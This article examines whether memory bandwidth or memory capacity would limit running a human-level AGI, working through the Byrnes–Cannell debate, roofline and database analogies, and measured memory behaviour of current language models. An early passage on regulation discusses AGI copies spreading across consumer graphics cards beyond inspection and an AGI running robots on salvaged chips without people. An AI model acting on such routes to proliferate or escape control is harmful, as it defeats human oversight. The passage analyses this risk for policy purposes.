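# Memory bandwidth or memory capacity: which would limit a running AGI

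## The question, and how memory limits a computer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Estimates of the hardware needed to run one differ by factors of thousands. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how many calculations per second thinking takes, and some comes from memory. Memory can limit a computer in two ways. Its capacity, the amount of data it can hold, may be too small for the machine's knowledge, or its bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data to the processor, may be too low.

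Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI, and Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI hardware and forecasting, have argued about these limits since 2022. Cannell thinks a brain-scale network would need about a hundred times the bandwidth of a good gaming graphics card. Byrnes argues that the useful knowledge in a mind is compact and that any one thought uses little of it, so a single card would probably be enough.

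### What Byrnes asked

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asks what hardware it would take to run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, meaning one that could invent new science and technology. Byrnes assumes that people already know how to build such an AGI and have spent about three years making the method efficient. The question does not cover training.

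In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the day, with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, would run such a system at human speed. He gave 85% to a weaker claim, that one gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or better. He presents both numbers as loose estimates. In June 2024 he published corrections, including one that raised his estimate of what an adult brain stores from 10 GB to 100 GB, but he kept both probabilities. He thinks the most likely way he could be badly wrong is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. He ranks unknown unknowns second and a basic confusion about memory third.

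The most obvious reason to ask whether memory bandwidth or capacity would limit a running AGI is regulation. A government that hopes to keep dangerous AGI from being run can look for clusters of thousands of expensive chips, but it can hardly inspect every gaming PC. By the time Byrnes wrote, about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently sold, mostly to individuals. According to the forum post *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested restricting chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, or hardware that can do 15,840 trillion operations a second or more. The RTX 4090 would meet the first criterion because it is made on a 5-nanometre process, though its computing power is far below the second.

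The number of copies also matters. A stock of 130,000 cards can run 130,000 minds if each needs one card, but only 1,300 if each needs a hundred.

Byrnes gives other reasons to care how much hardware an AGI needs. To do without people, an AGI would have to run robots on whatever chips it could salvage, which is implausible if each robot needs 10,000 high-end processors. If a gaming PC is anywhere near enough, some sceptics are wrong to say that AGI will never matter because running it would take an impossible amount of computing and electricity. Byrnes also thinks that if graphics cards people already own are sufficient, there is little weight in the "compute overhang" argument, which is that AGI is better invented early, while there are few chips for it to spread to.

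Byrnes also answers two objections to asking the question. The first is that bigger systems will always be smarter than smaller ones, so only the balance between them matters. He replies that a system able to make a pandemic is dangerous even if other systems are smarter, and that he doesn't trust the owners of the big systems to use them to protect everyone else. The second is that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest clusters in existence, so people can worry about more efficient ones later. He replies that a small group with modest hardware might build AGI first, and that people still need to think now about what comes after the first AGI.

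Earlier guesses about how powerful a computer AGI would need had ranged widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably fit it onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the 286 would work because of its memory capacity. The chip can address only 16 megabytes, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed in a complicated world, and it is probably too slow to work things out afresh instead of remembering them. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was that a human-parity system would need 3e17 operations a second (3 followed by 17 zeros) five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks that is at least 3,000 times too high.

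His own figure for the arithmetic is 1e14 operations a second. From Joe Carlsmith's report on the computing power of the brain, he takes an estimate that 1e13 to 1e14 spikes pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons, each second, and he allows one operation for each. He regards the total as a very conservative upper bound, because copying neurons one by one is a poor way to run the algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Cannell agrees with him on the number of spikes but disagrees about the computing resources, including memory, needed to reproduce them on a graphics card.

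### Compute, capacity and bandwidth

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second, measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Guru3D's *GPU Architecture* puts the RTX 4090 at 82.6 trillion FLOP/s, or about 8e13. *Memory capacity* is the number of bytes a memory can hold. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes that can move between the memory and the arithmetic units each second. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Founders Edition Review* gives the card's bandwidth as 1,008 GB a second, or about 1e12 bytes a second.

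The compute figure is the hardest to pin down because it depends on how precise the numbers have to be. The 82.6 trillion is for 32-bit numbers. GfxSpeak's *Feel the love for Nvidia's latest GPUs* lists 661 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,321 trillion for 8-bit ones. Lower precision doesn't change the bandwidth or capacity in bytes, but each number takes up fewer bytes.

A computer stores data and does arithmetic in different places, and the limit on speed that comes from moving data between them is called the *von Neumann bottleneck*. In an essay that Byrnes quotes, Cannell explains that the industry accepts this limit because chips that only store data are much cheaper per byte. The gap between computing speed and memory speed has grown. By his figures, a graphics processor of about 2022 could do up to 1e15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes, a ratio of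 1,000 to 1. For much of the era when ordinary processors did the work, the ratio was close to 1 to 1. A brain has no such gap, since a synapse both stores information and takes part in the calculation.

Chips have a small amount of very fast memory, called cache, beside the arithmetic units. A neural network of a few million weights (the learned numbers that store its knowledge) can stay there permanently. Networks with billions of weights do not fit, as *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024) explains, so the chip has to stream the weights from main memory repeatedly as it works. Any plausible AGI running on a gaming card would also be too large for the cache and would need its weights streamed in this way.

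Cannell wrote that a chip can fetch *only* 1e12 bytes a second, and Byrnes asked whether that might be plenty. Whether that bandwidth is enough depends on how much data the program has to read.

### Which resource runs out first

The test below is original arithmetic; neither Byrnes nor Cannell writes it out. Take what the system demands each second, or must hold, and divide by what one chip supplies:

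$$\text{chips needed} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{compute per chip}},\ \frac{\text{bytes read per second}}{\text{bandwidth per chip}},\ \frac{\text{bytes stored}}{\text{capacity per chip}}\right)$$

The number of chips needed is the largest of the three quotients, rounded up, and the resource with that quotient is the *binding constraint*. Adding more of either of the other two resources doesn't reduce the number of chips. The formula uses the largest quotient rather than the sum because a chip can fetch the next batch of data while it calculates with the previous one. The result is a minimum, because real programs rarely reach a chip's rated speeds and a system spread over many chips also spends time passing data between them.

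The compute quotient is easy to fill in. Byrnes's 1e14 operations a second, divided by 8.26e13, comes to 1.2 cards at 32-bit precision and well under one at 16-bit. The Metaculus median comes to about 3,600 cards at 32-bit precision. For the two memory quotients one more quantity is needed, the *read frequency*: how many times a second the average stored byte is needed. Write $M$ for the bytes stored and $f$ for the read frequency, so that the system reads $fM$ bytes a second. Write $B$ for a chip's bandwidth and $C$ for its capacity. Bandwidth demands more chips than capacity when

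$$\frac{fM}{B} > \frac{M}{C}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \frac{B}{C}.$$

The right-hand side is the chip's *full-read rate*, the number of times a second it can read its whole memory. For the RTX 4090 it is 1,008 GB a second divided by 24 GB, or 42 a second. (Byrnes gives a hundred reads a second because he divides by a 10 GB store rather than the card's full capacity.) Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip with 8,000 GB a second and 192 GB, has almost exactly the same rate, so the figure isn't peculiar to gaming cards.

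The number of chips the system needs depends on the size of the store, but $M$ cancels out of the comparison between the two memory limits, so only the read frequency determines which is tighter. If a mind needs its average byte fewer than 42 times a second, the cards bought to hold its knowledge will also provide more than enough bandwidth. Above 42, it will need extra cards for bandwidth, and some of their memory will be unused.

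Read frequency is an average, so it doesn't show how reads are spread across a store. If every byte is read 10 times a second, the read frequency is 10, and it is also 10 if one byte in a hundred is read 1,000 times a second and the rest hardly ever. The test gives the same result for both stores as long as everything sits in the same kind of memory.

Speed is where capacity parts company with the other two. A mind that runs twice as fast does twice the arithmetic and reads twice as many bytes each second, but it knows no more than it did. Take an invented example, a mind that stores 240 GB, does 1e14 operations a second at human speed, and reads its average byte 10 times a second. In RTX 4090s, at 32-bit precision, it needs:

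| Speed | For compute | For bandwidth | For capacity | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of human | 0.24 | 0.48 | 10 | Capacity |
| Human | 1.2 | 2.4 | 10 | Capacity |
| Five times human | 6.1 | 11.9 | 10 | Bandwidth |

The switch comes at 4.2 times human speed, where the read frequency passes 42. Any system that is short of capacity at human speed will become short of bandwidth or compute if someone runs it fast enough. Byrnes's weaker claim allows a fifth of human speed, which divides the compute and bandwidth quotients by five, but the mind still needs the same amount of memory.

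If someone's only card has half the bandwidth an AGI needs, the AGI runs at half speed. An AGI that needs twice the card's capacity won't fit in the card's memory, so the owner has to compress it, buy a second card or fetch the missing part from somewhere slower.

Running more copies of a mind affects memory differently from running one mind faster. Two minds that share nothing need twice as much of everything, but two copies of the same mind can share a single store and need extra capacity only for what each must remember for itself. If the copies work in step, each byte read from the shared store can serve both, which is called batching.

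### The five-minute rule and the roofline

The closest precedent for the read-frequency test comes from databases. In 1987 Jim Gray and Gianfranco Putzolu asked when it is cheaper to keep a page of data in memory than to fetch it from disk each time. Their answer, known as the five-minute rule, was to keep the page in memory if the database needs it at least once every five minutes. The break-even point at the time was actually 100 seconds, according to *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* (Gray and Graefe, 1997). Gray and Putzolu expected it to reach five minutes as prices changed.

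The reasoning treats memory as rented space. A page kept in memory costs rent the whole time, a page left on disk costs something at each access, and at some interval between accesses the two bills match. Gray and Graefe compute that interval as

$$\frac{\text{pages per MB of memory}}{\text{disk accesses per second}} \times \frac{\text{price of a disk}}{\text{price of a MB of memory}}.$$

They got 266 seconds with 128 pages to the megabyte, 64 accesses a second, a $2,000 disk and memory at $15 a megabyte. *Evolution of Buffer Management in Database Systems* (2025) gives an equivalent rule in terms of frequency: a page belongs in memory if its accesses per second exceed the cost of holding it divided by the cost of one disk access. Like $f > B/C$, this compares a frequency with a ratio of hardware figures. But it uses prices to decide where to store a piece of data, whereas $B/C$ contains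 no prices and is used to identify whether bandwidth or capacity is short in one kind of memory.

Gray and Graefe also proposed rating storage devices by "scan" time, the time it takes to read the whole device, which is the inverse of the full-read rate. In 1997, a gigabyte of memory took 2 seconds to read, and a 9 GB disk took half an hour. An RTX 4090 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory.

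The five-minute threshold has since shrunk. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues, 2025) modelled a coming generation of solid-state drives designed for small random reads. For 512-byte blocks, it put the break-even interval at about 34 seconds on an ordinary server processor and about 5 seconds on a graphics processor. Unlike the old rule, it also checks whether the memory has the bandwidth and capacity that the price-based threshold would require.

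For compute against bandwidth the standard tool is the roofline model. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, define a program's *operational intensity* as the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The speed it can reach is then

$$\min(\text{peak compute},\ \text{peak bandwidth} \times \text{operational intensity}).$$

Their first example is an AMD computer with a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes a second. A program that does one operation per byte can't exceed 15 billion operations a second, because the memory can't supply data any faster. At two operations per byte, the memory could support 30 billion, so the arithmetic units become the limit. On a graph, the bandwidth limit is a slope and the compute limit is a flat roof. They meet at the *ridge point*, the lowest number of operations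 per byte at which a program can use all of a chip's compute. These two limits are the first two quotients of the chip test in another form. The invented mind in the table does about 42 operations per byte read, and the RTX 4090 has its ridge point at 82 for 32-bit numbers, so the mind needs about twice as many cards for bandwidth as for compute.

Williams and colleagues measure the bandwidth that memory can sustain rather than relying on the rated figure, which can be much higher. One Intel machine in their comparison had a rated read bandwidth of 21.3 GB a second but delivered 5.9 GB a second on a standard benchmark.

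Ridge points have been rising for a long time. The next AMD chip in the same socket had a little over four times the compute but the same peak bandwidth, so its ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, the ridge point at 16-bit precision rose from 139 on the V100 to 281 on the B200, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). A program that does 200 operations per byte would keep all of a V100's arithmetic units busy but leave nearly a third of a B200's idle.

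The roofline has no term for capacity and assumes the data is already in the chip's memory. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* adds capacity as a third factor beside compute and bandwidth, because when the data doesn't fit, the chip has to fetch the rest over a much slower link, leaving most of its own bandwidth unused.

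## How memory limits today's language models

Large language models are the existing systems most similar to the one Byrnes asks about, and engineers have measured in detail how they use memory. A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one, and stores its knowledge in weights arranged in layers. In a *dense* model, every weight is used to produce every token. When a dense model serves one user, its read frequency therefore equals the number of tokens it writes per second, so at 30 tokens a second the chip must read each weight 30 times a second. An RTX 4090 can read its entire memory 42 times a second, so if the model's weights fill that memory, it can write at most 42 tokens a second.

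### One token, step by step

A request begins with *prompt reading*, which engineers call prefill. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for every token. With an 8,000-token prompt and 16-bit weights, the chip does about 8,000 operations for each byte of weights it reads. That is far above the B200's ridge point of 281, so compute limits the speed and bandwidth hardly matters.

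When a language model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. It uses this record, called the *KV cache*, to relate later tokens to earlier ones. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

*Token generation*, or decode, then produces one token per pass through the layers. In each layer the chip does three things:

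1. It reads the attention weights, uses them to compute a query, a key and a value for the latest token, and adds the key and value to the cache.
2. It reads the keys and values of the earlier tokens, compares the query with each key, and mixes the values in proportion to how well the keys match.
3. It reads the feed-forward weights and applies them to the result.

After the last layer, the model picks a token, and the next pass starts from that token. Every pass reads both the weights, whose size is fixed, and the cache, which grows with each token (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*, 2026).

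The model can't compute the next hundred tokens together, because each depends on the one before. So for a single user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches before it has to fetch another. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) timed prompt reading and output generation on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Longer prompts added less than two seconds to the total time, while 2,048 tokens of output raised it to 26 seconds.

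### One user on twenty chips

Suppose a dense model has 1.6 trillion weights of one byte each, or 1.6 TB. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, holds 80 GB, so the model needs at least 20 of them. Each chip can do roughly 3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and read about 3 TB a second from its memory. If each chip holds a twentieth of every layer, all 20 can work on the same token at once.

One pass takes 3.2 trillion operations, two for each weight, and the chips have to read all 1.6 TB:

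$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{3.2\times10^{12}}{20\times 3\times10^{15}} \approx 0.05\text{ ms} \qquad \text{reading: } \frac{1.6\text{ TB}}{20\times 3\text{ TB/s}} \approx 27\text{ ms}$$

For each token, the 20 chips take 27 milliseconds to read the weights from memory and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. They use about 0.2% of their computing power, and the user gets about 37 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, because this estimate leaves out the time the chips take to exchange results. The weights also fill the chips' memory exactly, which leaves no room for a KV cache.

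Forty chips would halve the reading time and double the speed, with half their memory empty. Utilisation would stay at 0.2%.

There are two ways to get more tokens from each byte read without adding users. The owner can store each weight in fewer bits, so each pass reads fewer bytes. The owner can also have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check all the guesses in one pass, since checking, like prompt reading, handles many tokens together. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, uses a drafting module that proposes five tokens at a time. When several guesses are right, one read of the weights yields several tokens. Wrong guesses waste only a little of the chip's spare arithmetic capacity.

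### Sharing each read

A provider with many customers has a much stronger remedy. If 100 people are waiting for a token from the 1.6 TB model, the chips can fetch each weight once and use it for all 100. Reading still takes 27 ms, but the chips now do 5 ms of arithmetic in that time, so utilisation rises to about 20%. At about 500 users, reading and arithmetic take equally long. Beyond that, compute is the limit, and each extra user lengthens the step.

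One person running the model alone ties up the same 20 chips as 500 people sharing them and gets a five-hundredth of the output. If each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, a provider needs 72,000 customers to have 500 using it at every moment, assuming demand is spread perfectly evenly. In practice it needs more, because demand falls at night. A hobbyist or a small firm can't attract that many customers, so large providers have an advantage in running models as well as in training them.

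Requests finish at different times, so a fixed batch would waste the slots of those that finish early. Modern servers therefore admit new requests between tokens, which is called continuous batching.

Copies of an AGI in one data centre could share memory reads in the same way, as long as they all keep the same weights. A single copy on a gaming PC would have no other copies to share reads with.

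### The cache fills the memory

Batching lets users share the model's weights, but each user needs a separate KV cache because their conversations differ. Each extra user adds a cache that the chip must store and then read every time it generates a token for that user.

These caches were very large in older models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, stores 4.5 MB for each token, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*. Each token has a key and a value in each of 96 layers, and each key or value consists of 12,288 two-byte numbers. A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 9 GB. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PAM* that 256 conversations of that length with another model of the same size need about 2,304 GB of cache, more than six times the 350 GB its weights take at 16-bit precision.

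*FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the more recent example of Qwen3-32B, an open model whose 32 billion weights take about 64 GB at 16-bit precision. That leaves 16 GB on an 80 GB H100. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB of cache, so the chip can serve at most eight such conversations at once.

The effect on speed is easy to work out. Write $W$ for the size of the weights, $K$ for each user's cache, $N$ for the number of users and $B$ for the bandwidth. As long as compute isn't the limit, the chip reads $W + NK$ bytes to give each user one token, so it produces

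$$\frac{NB}{W+NK}\ \text{tokens per second in all.}$$

The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB a second, according to Stratechery. At that rate, one user of Qwen3-32B would get about 51 tokens a second, and eight users would get about 42 each, or 335 in total. Going from one user to eight cuts each person's speed by less than a fifth and raises the chip's output more than sixfold. By the same formula, total output can't exceed $B/K$, which is 1,675 tokens a second here, however many users there are. The H100's memory is full at eight users, when output is only a fifth of that limit. Its arithmetic units are still almost idle, because a batch of eight does about eight operations for each byte of weights and the chip could do nearly 300.

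Eight users each get 42 tokens a second because the H100 can read its entire memory 42 times a second. When weights and caches fill the memory, the chip must read all of it to generate each user's next token, so every user's speed equals that rate. Capacity determines how many people can share the chip at that speed.

A cache also takes up memory while nobody is using it. When someone comes back to a conversation after ten minutes, the provider must reread the whole conversation unless it has kept the cache. According to DeepSeek figures cited by Wang and colleagues, the company's prompt-reading cluster received 608 billion tokens a day, of which 342 billion were already cached. Keeping caches for reuse needs capacity but almost no bandwidth until the user returns. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work that suggests efficient reuse can take up to four times as much memory for caches.

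### Where more users stop helping

The formula assumes that the chip reaches its rated bandwidth, and it predicts that output will level off as cache reads grow to exceed weight reads. Recasens and colleagues tested that prediction by running Mistral-7B and a similar model, Granite-8B, on a version of the H100 with 64 GB of memory and 1.62 TB/s of bandwidth. They used Nvidia's profiling tools to record what each part of the chip was doing.

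Reading the caches caused output to level off. During token generation, the chips used around 80% of their memory bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100%, while their matrix arithmetic units were active less than 30% of the time. Once a batch passed about 64 requests, the attention step took longer than the feed-forward step. At 258 requests, attention used 92% of the bandwidth and ran at 5.9 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of the chip's peak.

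Larger batches don't make the attention step more efficient, because it does a fixed amount of work on each byte of cache. Recasens and colleagues measured about four operations per byte whether the batch held four requests or 258. Longer prompts and outputs didn't change the ratio either. A larger batch lets more requests share each read of the weights, but it adds cache reads in proportion, and eventually those use up the bandwidth.

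In these tests, output also levelled off well before the memory was full. For one family of small models, a server could give up as much as 55 GB of its allocated memory and lose very little output. So bandwidth limited output before capacity did, whereas capacity is the first limit for Qwen3-32B on an H100. The size of the weights explains most of the difference. At 16-bit precision, a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 GB, which leaves plenty of room for caches on a 64 GB chip.

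The result also depends on the kind of attention. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports measurements on an H100 in which GPT-3's attention does about one operation per byte, whatever the batch size. Attention runs in many parallel *heads*, each with its own query, and in GPT-3 each head also has its own keys and values. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, instead stores one compressed entry per token and layer, which all 128 heads use. The chip therefore does 100 to 200 operations on each byte of cache, close to its ridge point. Models of this kind may reach the plateau that Recasens and colleagues found with Mistral and Granite much later, or not at all.

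### Shrinking the cache

Compressing the cache eases both memory limits because the chip has fewer bytes to hold and read. Cache sizes have fallen a lot since GPT-3. The last column below is calculated from the cache per token, even though GPT-3 could never take a conversation of that length.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.5 MB | 4,500 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | about 250 KB | about 250 GB |
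| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 KB | 69 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, reduces the size of its cache in three ways: it shrinks each entry, merges several tokens into one entry, and has some layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer. The savings multiply. The model stores most of its entries in 4-bit numbers, which take up about half the space of the 8-bit numbers used in its predecessor, V4-Flash. Its cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's. In addition, each layer keeps a more detailed record of the most recent tokens, but this covers a short, fixed-length window and doesn't grow with the conversation.

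The model also reads only part of what it stores. A small component called an indexer scores the entries, and attention then uses only the highest-scoring ones. Scoring a million tokens again in many layers would be slow, so in the second half of the network, one layer searches the whole conversation and picks about 16,000 promising positions. Later layers search only those positions, and each selects 512. Lengthening the conversation from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

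Selecting which entries to read reduces the bandwidth a model needs but not the memory capacity, because the chip has to keep every entry in case a later token needs it. Liu and colleagues point out that selective attention methods in general save no memory if they keep every entry, and that those that discard entries to save memory can lose something the model needs later. V4.1-Flash's memory savings come from compression.

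Qwen3-32B leaves 16 GB free on an H100, which fits the caches of eight conversations of 8,000 tokens. With caches as small as V4.1-Flash's, about 2,200 such conversations would fit, not counting the window of recent tokens. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache only marginally reduces its model's quality. That finding is the company's own, but the cache's size follows from the published design.

### Total and active weights

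In the models described so far, every weight is used for every token. In a *mixture of experts*, the feed-forward part of most layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In each of these layers, DeepSeek-R1's router picks eight of 256 experts, and every token also passes through one additional expert. Of the model's 671 billion weights, 37 billion are *active* for any one token. V4.1-Flash activates a smaller share when generating tokens, 16 billion of the 552 billion weights in its main network, or 2.9%. (Another 196 billion weights are in lookup tables that can stay in host memory.) During prompt reading, only 8 billion are active, because most of the prompt goes through just half of the layers.

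The router chooses experts again for each token, so all of them must be in memory even though most are idle at any moment. The capacity needed therefore depends on the total weights, while the bandwidth needed for one user depends on the active weights. At 42 tokens a second, a dense model reads each weight 42 times a second, while V4.1-Flash reads each weight only 1.2 times a second on average. By the test in the previous section, bandwidth would require more chips than capacity only if a single user ran V4.1-Flash at more than about 1,400 tokens a second. For one user at ordinary speeds, capacity is by far the tighter limit on a mixture of experts.

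Batching changes this, because different tokens go to different experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly and independently, the chance that none of $N$ tokens picks a given expert in DeepSeek-R1 is $(1-8/256)^N$. The share of experts that the chips must read is one minus that:

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Tokens served by each expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 |
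| 8 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 98% | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 32 |

With eight requests instead of one, the chips do eight times the work and read about seven times as many experts, because the requests share almost none. By 128 requests, the chips read nearly the whole model for every token, as with a dense model, but only four requests use each expert. A mixture of experts therefore needs a much larger batch than a dense model to keep its arithmetic units busy. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* calculates that batch size as the chip's ridge point multiplied by the number of experts and divided by the number each token uses. For DeepSeek-R1 on B200s at 16-bit precision, that is 281 × 256 / 8, or about 9,000 requests.

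Memory capacity determines whether that many requests fit. The paper's formula subtracts the weights from the chips' total memory and divides the remainder by the cache each request needs. For 32 B200s, a rough calculation that ignores working space and duplicated weights leaves about 4,800 GB for caches. At 4,000 tokens each, more than 16,000 requests would fit, so the chips could reach full use. At 8,000 tokens, about 8,300 would fit, which is slightly too few. At 128,000 tokens, only about 500 would fit, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle.

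The small cache complements the small number of active weights because it leaves room in memory for the large batches that the experts need. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1's output per chip is up to 41 times that of GPT-3, although it has 3.8 times as many weights. The paper also finds new bottlenecks in the links between chips and in uneven demand for experts. When demand is uneven, the other chips have to wait for the one that holds the most popular expert.

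### Four limits in one model

Researchers at Nvidia have put all of these limits into a single calculation. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, built a model called LIMINAL, which needs only a few totals: the operations and bytes that a language model requires for each token, and the compute, bandwidth, capacity and communication delay of the chips. The time for one step of token generation is

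$$T = \max(T_{\text{compute}},\ T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{exposed}},$$

where $T_{\text{memory}}$ is the size of the weights and all the caches divided by the combined bandwidth. Capacity comes in as a cap on the batch. The new term, $T_{\text{exposed}}$, is mostly *synchronisation*. When many chips share a layer, each works out part of the answer, and they must all combine their parts before any of them can go on. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, at 0.2 microseconds each in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one.

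They applied the model to Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-R1. Their baseline chip resembles one half of a current Nvidia processor. It has 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4 TB a second, and it can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

The larger Llama model shows that synchronisation also limits speed. With one user, it writes 86 tokens a second on eight chips and 776 on 128 chips, so 16 times the hardware makes it only nine times as fast. On 128 chips, reading the weights takes about 0.74 ms per token. The model's 126 layers require 378 exchanges between chips, which add 0.57 ms at 1.5 microseconds each. Even with unlimited bandwidth, these exchanges would limit the model to about 1,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth brings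 large gains, but that further increases bring little unless the exchanges also get faster.

They put memory capacity first because a model can't run without enough of it. The larger Llama needs 377 GB for its weights at 8-bit precision. One user with 64,000 tokens adds about 16 GB, and 32 such users add 504 GB, for a total of 881 GB. Compute is rarely the limit, and with few users the chips use 1% or less of it. The main exception they report is DeepSeek-V3 with a large batch and short conversations.

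Long conversations affect the two designs in opposite ways. With 32 users, lengthening the context from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 lowers the larger Llama's operations per byte from 63 to 41, because the chips spend more of their time reading caches, which need few operations per byte. The same change raises DeepSeek-V3's figure from 8 to 90, because at that batch size its compressed cache needs many more operations per byte than its experts do.

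LIMINAL gives upper limits because it assumes that chips fetch data ahead of time almost perfectly and that software adds no delay. But it also assumes that every step reads all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, which is nearly right for large batches but far too high for a single user, whose step needs only 37 billion of the 671 billion. If the active weights were spread evenly across 128 chips, the reading time would fall from 1.2 ms to less than 0.1 ms, and synchronisation would take most of the step. The study's single-user speeds for DeepSeek-V3 therefore understate what that design allows.

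### When each limit binds

The same 128 chips running the same model can hit any of the limits, depending on who is using them. The speeds below come from LIMINAL and are for the larger Llama. The numbers of users and the last column follow from its figures and formulas.

| Users | Tokens in each conversation | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in all | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
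| 1 | 4,000 | 776 | 776 | Bandwidth, then synchronisation |
| About 12,000 | 4,000 | 28 | 337,000 | Compute, with the memory full |
| About 380 | 128,000 | 42 | 16,000 | Capacity for the number of users, bandwidth for their speed |

With one user who wants speed, nearly all of the memory capacity is empty and nearly all of the compute is idle. The owner of a dense model would then gladly give up capacity for more bandwidth, and some chips make this possible. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, sells a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. By Stratechery's figures, it holds 44 GB, about half as much as an H100, and reads it at 21,000 TB a second. It can therefore read its entire memory about 480,000 times a second, compared with 42 for the H100. But once the weights and caches outgrow the 44 GB, the buyer needs another very expensive wafer.

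With 12,000 users and short conversations, the chips use each weight they fetch in so many calculations that arithmetic takes about 34 ms a step and reading memory only 24 ms. This is the cheapest way to produce tokens, but the slowest for each user. Some providers can save money without slowing users this much. For the smaller Llama at the same context length, Davies and colleagues calculate that letting each user's speed fall from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

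With long conversations, the caches of 380 users fill the memory, and that is too few users to keep the arithmetic units busy. Each step requires reading the whole memory, which this chip can do 42 times per second, so each user again gets 42 steps per second.

Stratechery expects demand to move towards long contexts as AI agents take over work that no person is waiting for. An agent that works through the night can be slow, but it needs its context and history, so slower, cheaper memory with more capacity would suit it better than today's fast chips. This is an analyst's forecast, and cache compression weakens part of the argument. In V4.1-Flash, a million tokens of history take less than 1 GB, while the weights take hundreds of gigabytes. A lone agent built that way would use most of its memory to store what the model learned in training, and very little for its current work.

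## How much a human-level system would have to store

The memory capacity an AGI needs depends largely on how much it has learned. Researchers usually approach this by estimating how much a human brain stores, and their estimates range from about a tenth of a gigabyte to 2.5 million gigabytes. Most of the low estimates are based on how fast people learn, while the high ones are based on the brain's structure, mainly the number of synapses.

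The low estimates are for *stored information*, meaning the size of what a system has learned when compressed as far as possible. A memory can have room for far more than it stores. For example, a new 1 TB disk with only a one-page letter on it stores a few kilobytes.

### What people learn and keep

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) uses several methods to estimate how much an ordinary adult has learned and still remembers, and arrives at around a billion bits, or 125 MB.

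*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would raise their scores. In many of the experiments, a second group took the same test without having seen the material, to show how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer used the difference between the groups to calculate how many bits people had remembered, then divided by the time they had spent studying. The result was nearly two bits a second for every kind of material.

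Storing two bits a second for 70 years, including during sleep, would take about 550 MB. Landauer also accounted for how fast people forget, which lowers the total. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

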